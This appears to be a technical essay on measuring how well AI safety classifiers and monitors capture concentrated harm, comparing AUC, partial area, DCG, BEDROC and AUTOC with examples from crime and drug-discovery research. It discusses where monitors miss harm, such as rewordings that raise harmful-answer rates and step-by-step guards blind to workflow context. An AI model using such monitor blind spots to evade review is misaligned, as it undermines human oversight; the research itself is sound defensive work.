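|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Every classifier caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 6.4 for Llama Guard 3. The choice of harm value can also change which classifier looks best. The attention probe had a higher AUC than gpt-oss-safeguard and caught more of the refused requests, but the probe caught 22 percent of the requests the model answered, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 55 percent.

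Karne's claim that catching a request the model would refuse anyway "adds nothing" is too strong if the user can try again. A request that the model answers 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of getting eight refusals in a row, so Karne's test would usually count it as refused. Multiplying the harm value by the chance of a harmful answer is better than setting it to zero after a few refusals. The harm values also need updating whenever the company changes its AI model.

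The table below uses invented numbers to compare the four options. It assumes that a flag prevents all the harm and that the user can do nothing without an answer.

| Request | Yes-or-no label | Severity | Chance that the user succeeds | Expected harm if answered | Chance that the model answers | Preventable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent | 1 | 24 | 1% | 0.24 | 1% | 0.0024 |
| Phishing email | 1 | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 10% | 0.24 |
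| Threatening message | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 90% | 0.72 |

All three requests get the same yes-or-no label. The nerve agent request ranks first by severity, the phishing email by expected harm, and the threatening message by preventable harm. But if its severity were 100,000, the nerve agent request would rank first on all three measures.

### Risk and benefit in other fields

Doctors often start with the patients at highest risk, and advertisers with the customers most likely to buy. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) points out that some patients are too sick for a treatment to help, and some customers are very unlikely to buy whatever advertising they see. Acting on the people at highest risk therefore does not always make the most difference.

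Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this with data from the online advertising company Criteo. They trained one model to predict who would visit a website without seeing an ad, and another to predict whose chance of visiting would rise most after seeing one. They compared the two rankings on a separate sample of 320,000 people, half of whom the advertisers had targeted.

For visits, ranking by benefit scored 25 percent higher on a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the list. The advantage disappeared once the advertisements reached more than 10 percent of people. The two rankings did not differ significantly on the Qini coefficient, which, like the area, uses rank weights that fall evenly down the list. For turning visitors into customers, they did not differ significantly on either measure. A company that can flag only 1 percent of its requests uses only the top of the list, where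 the two rankings differed most.

Ranking by benefit doesn't always help, however. In two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, neither risk-based nor benefit-based rankings did significantly better than a random order. Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. To estimate it, researchers usually need a large randomised trial, whereas they can often build a risk score from existing records.

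AI companies have an advantage here because they can run a prompt through the model without sending anyone the answer, as Karne did, and see what the model would have output without a flag. They still can't observe what the user would have done with the answer.

Preventable harm can also be negative, because blocking a useful answer may hurt someone. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing and found the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than for any AI model they tested. The concentration curve needs non-negative harm values, so a company has to account for this harm separately, as part of the penalty it assigns to a false alarm.

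### Prompts, steps, conversations and accounts

The company also has to decide what counts as one item on the list. An agent may take many steps to complete a task, so a test that labels every step gives long tasks more influence than short ones.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on whether each step or each interaction counts equally. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) re-examined the published results of TS-Guard, a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run, on a dataset of 731 steps from 197 interactions. Its F1 was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction counted equally. The 72 harmful interactions averaged 7.29 steps, while the 125 harmless ones averaged 1.65. Harmful interactions were therefore 37 percent of all interactions but contained 72 percent of the steps.

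TS-Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful items and on harmless ones, rose from 0.754 to 0.776, so its lower F1 doesn't mean that it is worse at telling harmful from harmless. Much of the original F1 came from the mix of steps. A classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.836 by step, but only about 0.54 by interaction. TS-Guard's lead over that classifier is therefore larger when interactions count equally.

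The same change would raise the area even if the classifier's AUC stayed the same, because the area depends on the share of harmful items. With graded harm values, the company could also count the same harm several times. If an agent takes seven steps towards one harmful result and each step has the full harm value, the total is seven times too high. The company can divide the harm among the steps, or assign it to the step where a flag could still prevent it.

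Judging steps one at a time creates another problem, because the danger of an action may depend on what came before. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of office workflows that end in the same action, only one of which breaks company policy. For example, an agent may copy a draft email campaign to an outside marketing platform, which is routine unless an earlier step added confidential pricing information to the draft.

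A language model that judged only the final action detected 9 percent of 100 such violations. When it also worked out the state of the workflow, such as what the draft contained and who had approved it, it detected 96 percent. Judging the final action more accurately could not close this gap, because both members of a pair would still get the same score and the AUC across all the pairs would be exactly 0.5.

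Giving a classifier the earlier steps isn't always enough either. A rule-based guard that had access to them still left 92 percent of these violations in place, while GuardAgent, a stronger system that analyzes the whole workflow, left 39 percent. The people who assign harm values also need the history, because if they see only the final action, they will give the harmful and harmless versions the same value.

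Cong and colleagues also audited an online retailer's marketing agent. Over four weeks, 8 percent of its workflows ended in a policy violation. But 61 percent of risky workflows had an unresolved violation, because the audit also counted actions that would have broken the rules if they had gone ahead. For instance, a draft containing restricted information might not yet have left the company. Harm values based only on outcomes would be zero for such a near miss, even though flagging it at that point could prevent the harm.

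A user can spread a harmful project over several messages that look innocent on their own. Hu et al. and Karne tested only single messages, so their results don't show how much harm builds up over a conversation. If reviewers read whole conversations, the company should rank conversations and measure its review budget in conversations.

The company's main option for dealing with a harmful account is to suspend the user, which prevents future requests but can't undo past ones. An account's harm value should therefore be the harm its owner would go on to cause, and past requests are only evidence of that. On this view, refused requests can matter a great deal. Flagging one refused request for a weapon may prevent almost no harm by itself, but it may identify someone who will keep trying until a model answers.

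## How much of the total harm do a few requests carry?

A classifier that misses one harmful request in twenty misses about 5 percent of the harm if all the harmful requests are equally bad, but it could miss more than half if one request does more harm than all the others combined. How much the choice of measure matters therefore depends on how unequally harm is distributed across requests, and there is less evidence on this than one might expect.

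### Rare harm and unequal harm

Harm can be concentrated because few requests do any harm at all, or because a few of the harmful requests are far worse than the others. The Gini coefficient of the whole list mixes the two. Let p be the share of requests that carry any harm, and let G be the Gini coefficient among those requests alone. With the worst requests first, the Lorenz curve of the whole list is the curve for the harmful requests squeezed into the first p of the horizontal axis, followed by a flat line at 100 percent. The area under the harmful requests' own curve is (1 + G)/2, so the area under the whole curve is p(1 + G)/2 + (1 − p). The Gini coefficient is twice this area minus 1:

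overall Gini coefficient = 1 − p + pG.

In the list of ten requests, p and G are both 0.5, which gives the 0.75 found earlier.

When one request in a thousand is harmful, raising G from 0 to 0.9 moves the overall coefficient only from 0.999 to 0.9999. A team would have to know the overall coefficient to at least four decimal places to recover G from it.

*Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how AI models may undermine their users' judgement, found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, the overall coefficient is at least 0.9992. But p depends on how severe a case must be to count. With moderate cases included, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to harm users' judgement, which lowers the minimum coefficient to 0.92.

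When few requests are harmful, a small review budget is workable. If 100 of a company's 100,000 daily requests are harmful, reviewers who can read 1,000 a day have room for all of them. How unequally the harm is divided among those 100 matters less for the size of the budget, unless the reviewers can read fewer than 100 requests, but it determines how much harm a single missed request can do.

In *Compared to what?*, the criminologists Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017) measured how crime in Cincinnati was spread across addresses, street segments and neighbourhoods, first including all of these places and then only those with at least one crime.

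| Unit | Gini coefficient, all units | Gini coefficient, units with crime | Share of crime in the worst 10%, all units | Share of crime in the worst 10%, units with crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.90 | 0.37 | 80% | 38% |
| Street segment | 0.80 | 0.57 | 63% | 45% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.44 | 0.44 | 38% | 38% |

About 83 percent of the 115,769 addresses had no crime, so the formula gives 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.37, or 0.89, close to the 0.90 in the table. Including the crime-free addresses makes addresses look like the most unequal unit instead of the least. A company that switches from ranking accounts to ranking single prompts could see a similar jump in the overall coefficient because a larger share of its items are harmless.

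### When there are fewer incidents than accounts

Leaving out the zeros can also mislead. Many addresses with any crime have exactly one, the minimum, so they look equal. Eck and colleagues expect that with ten years of data the curve for addresses would look more like the others.

Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, propose a correction for this situation. If a city has 100 streets and 50 crimes, even the most equal spread leaves half the streets with none, so the diagonal is an impossible standard. They keep the Lorenz curve but replace the diagonal with a "line of maximal equality". With n places and c crimes, where c is less than n, this line rises n/c times as steeply as the diagonal and reaches 100 percent at c/n. The generalised Gini coefficient compares the curve with that line:

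generalised coefficient = 1 − (n/c)(1 − ordinary coefficient).

The correction doesn't change the ordinary coefficient when there are at least as many crimes as places. In The Hague, which has 14,375 street segments, police recorded 7,135 assaults and 37,121 break-ins from 2007 to 2009. The ordinary coefficients were 0.86 for assaults and 0.73 for break-ins. The correction lowers the assault figure to 0.72 and leaves the break-in figure at 0.73, so the apparent difference came from assaults being rarer.

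Solving the earlier formula for G gives the same expression, with 1/p in place of n/c. The earlier formula removes every street without an assault, while Bernasco and Steenbeek remove only as many as must be empty because there were fewer assaults than streets. There were enough assaults to reach 50 percent of the streets, but they happened on 23 percent. Removing every street without an assault would give a coefficient of about 0.4.

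Bernasco and Steenbeek's standard is still stricter than chance. If the assaults had fallen on streets at random, some streets would have had two or three, and the generalised coefficient would have been about 0.35 instead of 0. Other researchers simulate randomly placed crimes and use the average curve as the reference. Bernasco and Steenbeek prefer their own formula because it is easier to compute, but the simulation gives a better idea of how much of the concentration is due to chance.

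A team that counts confirmed incidents per account could overestimate how concentrated the risk is. With 1,000 incidents and 100,000 accounts, the ordinary Gini coefficient is at least 0.99 even if every account is equally risky. Using expected harm avoids this problem, because expected harm can be spread over any number of requests.

### How heavy the tail could be

A standard model for very unequal amounts is the Pareto distribution. In this model, the share of cases above a value x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. For a above 1, the average of the cases above any threshold is the threshold times a/(a − 1). The average harm among the worst share q of cases is therefore larger than the overall average by the ratio of their threshold to the smallest value, and that ratio is q^(−1/a). Multiplying by q gives the share of the total that they hold:

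share of harm held by the worst q = q^(1 − 1/a).

| a | Worst 20% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 86% | 66% | 53% | 0.83 |
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 3% | 0.33 |

The value of 1.1 corresponds to the estimate for wealth in the United States in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, which writes the exponent as 2.1 under a different convention. The rule that 20 percent of people own 80 percent of the wealth holds when a is about 1.16, as *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics (2013)* shows.

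Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and the harm values of those requests follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.1. The worst 1 percent of harmful requests would then account for 66 percent of all harm. That is one request in 100,000, or about one a day for the company in the example. With a = 2, the same requests would account for 10 percent, and missing one of them would matter much less. These shares assume an unlimited population. A single day's list would usually show less concentration because it contains few extreme cases.

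Nobody appears to have estimated *a* for the harm that AI requests cause. Researchers have mostly measured the chance that a model gives a harmful answer.

### The chance of a harmful answer

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how this chance varies between queries with the same aim. They picked ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. In most experiments, they then calculated the probability that a model would respond with one particular harmful sentence.

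The highest probability rose with the number of queries, and its logarithm shrank towards zero as a power of that number. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries might have a 1 in 100 million chance of success, the worst of 10,000 a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the worst of a million a 1 in 100 chance. Each hundredfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the odds. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for these substances were within a factor of ten.

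They also fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of extrapolating from the ten highest. The log-normal forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their own method. So the most dangerous queries were worse than one would expect from the ordinary ones, which supports the premise as far as probabilities go.

But Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected number of harmful answers is ten. Any 1 percent of the queries carries only 1 percent of the risk, so no classifier could find most of it by flagging a few requests.

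A test that takes one answer per prompt would miss most of this variation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put each of 313 harmful queries to five fairly small open-weight models, 10,000 times per model. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the queries, but 74 percent of them produced a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

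To estimate small probabilities from fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates matched the direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Another model, Grok-3, then reworded 309 of the queries 25 times each, without any attempt at trickery. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 answered harmfully was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most effective rewording. One person who happens to use that rewording adds as much expected harm as about 200,000 people who use the original. A classifier that reads only the text may well give both versions the same score.

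Neither set of queries came from real traffic, and the models in both studies are older or smaller than the ones most people now use. The results show that probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude between similar requests, but we can't use them to estimate how often people send each kind.

### The size of the harm

Both studies recorded whether an answer was harmful but not how harmful it was. A probability can't exceed 1, so among requests that a model nearly always answers, any large difference in expected harm has to come from the size of the harm or the likelihood that the user carries it out.

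The size of a harm and its probability can also offset each other. Take three requests with harms of 1, 100 and 10,000. If each has the same chance of leading to harm, the third holds 99 percent of the expected harm. If the chances are 10 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent, each request has an expected harm of 0.1, so there is no concentration. The second case is plausible because companies train models hardest against the worst requests, and the worst harms are often the most difficult to carry out. Testing whether it holds would require measuring both size and probability on the same requests.

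Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, come closest to measuring the size of harm. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models, and three AI judges graded each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. They combined the grades into a score H between 0 and 1, converted it to a "log-risk" of −ln(1 − H), and reported the average log-risk over all prompts and over the worst 5 percent.

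To find the share of the total that comes from the worst 5 percent of prompts, we can multiply their average by 0.05 and divide by the overall average. This share is 53 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average risk of the eleven models and Llama the highest, so the safest model had the most concentrated harm. This may be the first kind of concentration again, since a safer model has more prompts with a score close to zero.

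The shares also depend on using log-risk, which doubles when H rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Abhishek and colleagues warn that the scores are meaningful only as an order, so one shouldn't read 53 percent as a share of real harm. Despite their argument that averages hide the worst failures, the average and the worst-5-percent figure in their results rank the eleven models the same way, except for one swap between neighbours.

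Severity grades have the opposite problem, because they limit how concentrated the harm can look. With weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm, the worst 1 percent of harmful requests can account for at most about 20 percent of the total, even if one of them could kill thousands of people.

Eck and colleagues cite research showing that most terrorist attacks and most wars kill few people, while a handful kill enormous numbers. If AI misuse leads to similar events, its harm may be just as concentrated in a few of them. But this is an analogy, and it is based on harm that has already happened, while a company has to rank requests before it knows which ones will lead to harm.

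### Accounts

Harm might also be concentrated in a few accounts even when no single request stands out. *Form Without Function (2026)* examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ten of its 30,528 authors wrote 141,258 of the 688,418 toxic, manipulative or malicious items, or 20.5 percent. A Pareto distribution with *a* ≈ 1.25 would give them the same share, but one point isn't enough to establish the shape of the curve. The 20.5 percent counts every item equally, so it doesn't measure how much damage the ten authors did.

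Crime is similarly concentrated among human offenders. When Eck and colleagues pooled studies of people who had committed at least one crime, the most active 10 percent accounted for an average of 41 percent of the crimes. In studies that also included people with no crimes, the figure was 66 percent. These percentages are also based on counts of crimes, so a shoplifting and a murder count equally.

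AI companies have better data but publish little of it in a usable form. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 but does not break them down by severity. For its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) chose cases because they were notable, and it says they are not typical.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Each score is a sum of points, from 0 to 100, for the threat the user poses, the help the model gave and the actual or possible impact. The average was 46.8, so no account can score more than about 2.1 times the average. The worst eight accounts, about 1 percent, can hold at most about 2 percent of the total score, however much damage they did.

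Guru and colleagues designed the score to show which accounts need attention, and it suits that purpose. An account with working malware but no known victim still gets a high score, whereas it would score zero if the components were multiplied. But adding up these scores across accounts does not measure total harm. The sample of 832 accounts was also limited to those with enough detail about what the users had done.

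One account, which belonged to an espionage group, received the maximum score of 100. The group broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries and used Claude to carry out much of the operation. It used 30 hacking techniques, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. Counting requests might not have either, since Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous users were often not the most prolific.

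### Tasks for AI agents

For the actions of AI agents, the premise rests on an argument in an online essay, *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, which proposes that fewer than 1 percent of tasks carry catastrophic risk and that companies should reserve their most expensive safety measures for those. If the measures make an action cost 100 times as much but apply to only 0.1 percent of actions, they add about 10 percent to the total cost, so a competitor who skipped them would gain little.

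The essay suggests two ways to separate out these tasks. One is to recognise them, since work on a major company's database is plainly more critical than work on a local copy. The other is for a company to create the concentration itself by arranging the work so that only a few agents can do anything dangerous, much as firms give only a few employees direct access to the bank account.

The author concedes that risk may be spread over so many tasks that nobody can isolate it, but does not expect this. The essay has no data on tasks or harm, and its figures of 1 percent and 0.1 percent are assumptions. Its examples are tasks whose importance is obvious in advance, but in LatentRiskBench's office workflows, the same routine action was harmless or harmful depending on earlier steps. If half the catastrophic risk lies in tasks that look ordinary, extra checks on the obviously critical ones can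 remove at most the other half.

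## Does the area reward putting the worst requests first?

The area rewards putting the worst requests first, but only slightly. It gives harm the most weight at the top of the ranking, but the weight falls so slowly that harm ranked far below what reviewers can read counts nearly as much. Even when one request accounts for more than half the harm, a classifier that ranks it too low for anyone to read can have a larger area than one that ranks it first, by ranking the other requests better.

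### An average over every budget

The horizontal axis of the concentration curve runs from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve is also its average height:

area = ∫₀¹ C(u) du,

where u is the review budget and C(u) is the capture at that budget. The area is therefore the average capture over all review budgets from 0 to 100 percent, and a budget of 70 percent counts as much as a budget of 1 percent. A company that relies on human reviewers will never read 70 percent of its traffic.

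Review budgets of up to 1 percent of requests cover one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. A classifier that places no harmful requests in the first 1 percent of the list and all of them immediately afterwards has an area of 0.99, yet a company that can read only 1,000 of its 100,000 requests would find no harmful ones.

The rank weights show the same thing because they fall in a straight line. On a list of a million requests, a unit of harm has a weight of almost 1 at rank 1, 0.999 at rank 1,000 and 0.98 at rank 20,000. Moving a request down 1,000 places reduces its contribution to the area by the same amount anywhere on the list, whether it drops from first place to just below the last request that reviewers read or from rank 600,000 to rank 601,000.

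There is an argument for treating all budgets alike when nothing is known about them. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) works out what happens if a company picks the share of requests to flag at random, with every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If misses and false alarms are equally costly on average, and p is the share of requests that are harmful, then

expected loss = 1/2 − p(1 − p)(2·AUC − 1).

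A higher AUC always means a lower loss, so AUC is the right measure for a company in that position. The paper calls the assumption reasonable where the flagging rate may change easily or reliable information is missing. But the position is a strange one. Under the formula, if one request in a thousand is harmful, raising AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the expected loss only from 0.4992 to 0.4991. The company flags half its traffic on average, so nearly all its losses are false alarms, and a better classifier can do little to reduce them. *Threshold Choice Methods* also finds that matching the flagging rate to known costs lowers the expected loss by 1/6 for any classifier, so knowing roughly how much to flag helps far more here than a better ranking does.

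### A million requests and a thousand reviews

Suppose the company's traffic grows to 1,000,000 requests a day while its reviewers can still read only 1,000, so the review budget falls to 0.1 percent. One request carries 60 percent of the day's harm, and 1,000 others share the rest equally. This case is extreme but not absurd, because under a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.1, the worst 0.1 percent of harmful requests (about one in 1,001) would hold 53 percent of the harm.

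The company is choosing between two new classifiers, A and B. A puts the worst request at rank 1 and the other harmful ones near rank 100,000. B puts the worst request at rank 20,000 and the others near rank 50,000. If the company reviews the top 1,000 requests, A captures 60 percent of the harm and B captures none.

For A, the average rank of a unit of harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100,000, or about 40,000. For B, it is 0.6 × 20,000 + 0.4 × 50,000, or 32,000. The areas are therefore 0.960 for A and 0.968 for B, so a company that chose by area would deploy B, which finds nothing.

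| Review budget | Capture for A | Capture for B | Contribution to the difference in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | 60% | 0% | 0.012 in favour of A |
| 2 to 5% | 60% | 60% | none |
| 5 to 10% | 60% | 100% | 0.020 in favour of B |
| 10 to 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

B has the larger area because it leads by 40 percentage points at budgets between 5 and 10 percent, where reviewers would read 50,000 to 100,000 requests a day. A's lead is 60 points and covers every budget the company could afford, but it spans only 2 percent of the axis, compared with 5 percent for B's.

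B leads by much more on AUC, with about 0.95 against A's 0.90. The worst request is only one of the 1,001 harmful requests that AUC counts equally, so moving it from rank 1 to rank 20,000 lowers the AUC by about 0.00002. The same move lowers the area by 0.012, 600 times as much. Counting severity shrinks B's lead from 0.05 to 0.008. If the worst request carried more than about 71 percent of the harm, A would have the larger area, but B would still have the higher AUC however bad that request was.

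A large area does guarantee some capture, though only at large budgets. The average unit of harm is a share 1 − area of the way down the list, so at most (1 − area)/u of the harm can lie beyond a share u. This gives

capture at budget u ≥ 1 − (1 − area)/u.

A's area of 0.960 guarantees that it captures at least 60 percent of the harm at a budget of 10 percent, and A captures exactly 60 percent just below that budget. B's area of 0.968 doesn't guarantee that it captures any harm at budgets below 3.2 percent. To be sure of capturing half the harm with a budget of 0.1 percent, the company would need an area of at least 0.9995.

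### Choosing where the credit goes

Other measures also multiply each harm value by a weight that depends on its rank, add up the results and divide by the total harm, but they use different weights. Statisticians call such sums linear rank statistics. Clémençon and Vayatis (2008), in *Empirical performance maximization for linear rank statistics*, show that AUC and several measures designed to emphasise the top of a list belong to this family. Their version adds up a function of the rank over the harmful cases, and multiplying each term by its harm value extends it to graded harm. Sorting by expected harm is best at every budget, so the ideal classifier is the same under all these measures. They differ only in how heavily they penalise the errors of an imperfect classifier.

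The rank weights can be read as a guess about the review budget. A score can also be written as a weighted sum of captures at different budgets, so the drop in weight between place k and place k + 1 is the emphasis on a budget of exactly k requests. The area's weights drop by the same amount at every place, so it puts equal emphasis on every budget. Capture at a single budget puts all the emphasis on that budget, because the weight is 1 down to the last request that reviewers read and 0 below it.

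The partial area is a compromise between the two. It averages the capture over budgets up to some maximum b:

partial area = (1/b) ∫₀ᵇ C(u) du.

A request a share t of the way down the list has a weight of 1 − t/b, or 0 if t is greater than b. With a maximum b of 1 percent, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0. With a maximum of 10 percent, B leads by 0.68 to 0.60. The two scores are equal at 8 percent, and A scores higher below that. The company can therefore choose A without knowing its budget precisely, as long as it is confident that 8 percent is a generous upper limit.

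Clémençon and Vayatis describe another way to restrict attention to the top of the ranking, called the local AUC. It keeps the ordinary straight-line weights above a cutoff and sets them to zero below it. For the top 1 percent, the weights fall only from 1 to 0.99 before the cutoff, so at small budgets the local AUC with harm values is almost the same as capture at the cutoff.

### Discounts from search engines

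Search engines have a similar problem, because people look at the first few results and rarely get to the thousandth. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, proposed discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, which divides the value of each document by the logarithm of its rank. With base 2, the first document keeps its full value and a document at any later rank r has a weight of

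1 / log₂ r.

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) reduces a document's value by a discount that grows with its rank. Its creators wanted this discount to be "not too steep", since some users keep reading down the list, so they rejected dividing by the rank. They divided by its base-2 logarithm instead, which leaves a document at rank 1,024 with a tenth of its value. DCG already accepts graded values, so it can use harm values directly.

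For A, the worst request contributes 0.60 and the others contribute 0.02, for a total of 0.62. For B, they contribute 0.04 and 0.03, for a total of about 0.07. Järvelin and Kekäläinen also divide by the score of the perfect order, which is 0.65 here. This gives 0.96 for A and 0.10 for B.

DCG scores the right classifier higher in this example, but its weights suit a person scanning search results better than a team that can review 1,000 requests. If the worst request moves from rank 1 to rank 16, its contribution falls from 0.60 to 0.15, although the team reads it either way. If it moves from rank 1,000 to rank 2,000, the team no longer reads it, but its contribution falls only from 0.060 to 0.055. DCG places half of its emphasis on review budgets of two or three requests and about 2 percent on budgets between 500 and 2,000.

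Raising the base of the logarithm partly fixes this. Järvelin and Kekäläinen apply no discount to ranks below the base, so a company could use base 1,000 and give full credit to everything its reviewers read. The scores would then be 0.84 for A and 0.67 for B. However, the discount grows very slowly after rank 1,000, so even the last of a million requests keeps half its value.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen criticised "normalized recall", an earlier measure based on the area between the ideal curve and the actual one, because it did not account for degrees of relevance and was strongly affected by a single relevant document found very late. Using harm values fixes the first problem but not the second. Moving a request with 1 percent of the harm from the top of the list to the very bottom lowers the area by 0.01, at least as much as finding no harm in the first 1 percent of the list and all of it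 just afterwards.

### Exponential weights from drug discovery

Chemists looking for new drugs often rank a large library of compounds by computer and test only the first few in the laboratory. They call getting the active compounds near the top "early recognition". Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, conclude that AUC, the average rank of the active compounds and the area under the "accumulation curve" all have the same faults for this purpose. The accumulation curve is the concentration curve with yes-or-no labels, so their criticism applies directly to the area under the concentration curve. It also applies to graded harm values, which change how much each request counts but not the straight-line weights.

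Their alternative is BEDROC, short for Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC, in which the weight at rank r is

e^(−αr/n).

The score is then rescaled so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1. The parameter α sets how quickly the credit shrinks down the ranking. *Benchmark of four popular virtual screening programs*, which used BEDROC on 102 protein targets, reports that the top 8 percent of compounds account for 80 percent of the score when α is 20, the top 2 percent when it is 80.5, and the top 0.5 percent when it is 321.9. Putting 80 percent of the weight on the top 0.1 percent would require an α of about 1,600.

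We can put harm values into the same formula and leave out the rescaling, which makes little difference here. A and B then score 0.65 and 0.55 when α is 20, 0.60 and 0.13 when α is 80.5, and 0.60 and 0.001 when α is 321.9. B scores higher than A if α is below about 8, because the exponential curve is then nearly straight over the part of the list that matters.

These weights also correspond to a guess about the budget, because the score is very nearly the average capture when the budget follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. That mean is 5 percent for an α of 20 and 0.3 percent for an α of 321.9. A company that expects to review about 0.1 percent of its traffic would set α to 1,000. Basing α on the expected budget is easier to defend than copying the value of 20 from drug discovery.

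### Logarithmic and linear weights

For medical treatments and advertising, Yadlowsky and colleagues compare two measures that start from the same curve. They take the average benefit among the top share u of people and subtract the average benefit in the whole population. AUTOC is the area under the resulting curve. The Qini coefficient multiplies the height of the curve by u before taking the area. With harm values in place of benefits, and h̄ for the average harm value, they are

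AUTOC = h̄ ∫₀¹ (C(u)/u − 1) du

Qini = h̄ ∫₀¹ (C(u) − u) du = h̄ (area − 1/2).

The Qini coefficient therefore always ranks classifiers in the same order as the area. The weight it gives a request at a fraction t of the way down the list is 1/2 − t, so, as Yadlowsky and colleagues note, it treats the beginning and the end of the list symmetrically. AUTOC uses the weight −ln t − 1, which rises steeply near the top. In units of the average harm value, A scores 8.2 on AUTOC and B scores 2.5, but B scores slightly higher on the Qini coefficient, at 0.468 to A's 0.460.

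In *Precedence-Aware Resource Allocation*, Gilster and Tang (2026) describe AUTOC as the average improvement "at every possible resource level". That description would also fit the Qini coefficient, but the Qini coefficient averages the total harm found, which is small at small budgets with any classifier, while AUTOC averages the harm found per review, which can be very large at small budgets. If the first request on a list of a million holds 60 percent of the harm, reviewing it finds 600,000 times as much harm as reviewing a random request would on average.

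This makes AUTOC very sensitive to the first few places. Moving the worst request from rank 1 to rank 1,000 lowers A's score by about 4.1, although the reviewers would still read it. *Virtual screening of potentially endocrine-disrupting chemicals against nuclear receptors* uses a related measure that avoids this problem. It is called logAUC, and it is the area under the accumulation curve when the horizontal axis is logarithmic and runs from 0.1 to 100 percent. Every request in the top 0.1 percent gets full credit. Below that, the weight falls by a third of full credit with each tenfold increase in rank, reaching zero at the end of the list. With harm values, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.51.

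A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold range of budgets the same weight, so the range from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as the range from 10 to 100 percent. The ordinary area gives the second range 100 times as much weight as the first. If a company knows its budget only to within a factor of ten or so, equal weight on each tenfold range expresses its uncertainty more naturally than equal weight on each percentage point. The company can also end the axis at the largest budget it can imagine. Between 0.1 and 10 percent, the average on a logarithmic scale is 0.60 for A and 0.27 for B.

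### Top weights don't replace harm values

Most of these measures are usually calculated from counts of cases. The table gives the scores of A and B with harm values and with yes-or-no labels, which give all 1,001 harmful requests equal weight.

| Measure | Weight at share t of the list | A, harm values | B, harm values | A, labels | B, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 − t | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
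| Qini coefficient | 1/2 − t | 0.460 | 0.468 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Capture at 0.1% | 1 up to 0.1%, then 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Partial area up to 1% | 1 − t/0.01, then 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| DCG, base 2 | 1/log₂(nt) | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| Exponential, α = 20 | e^(−20t) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| logAUC | −log₁₀(t)/3, at most 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| AUTOC | −ln t − 1 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

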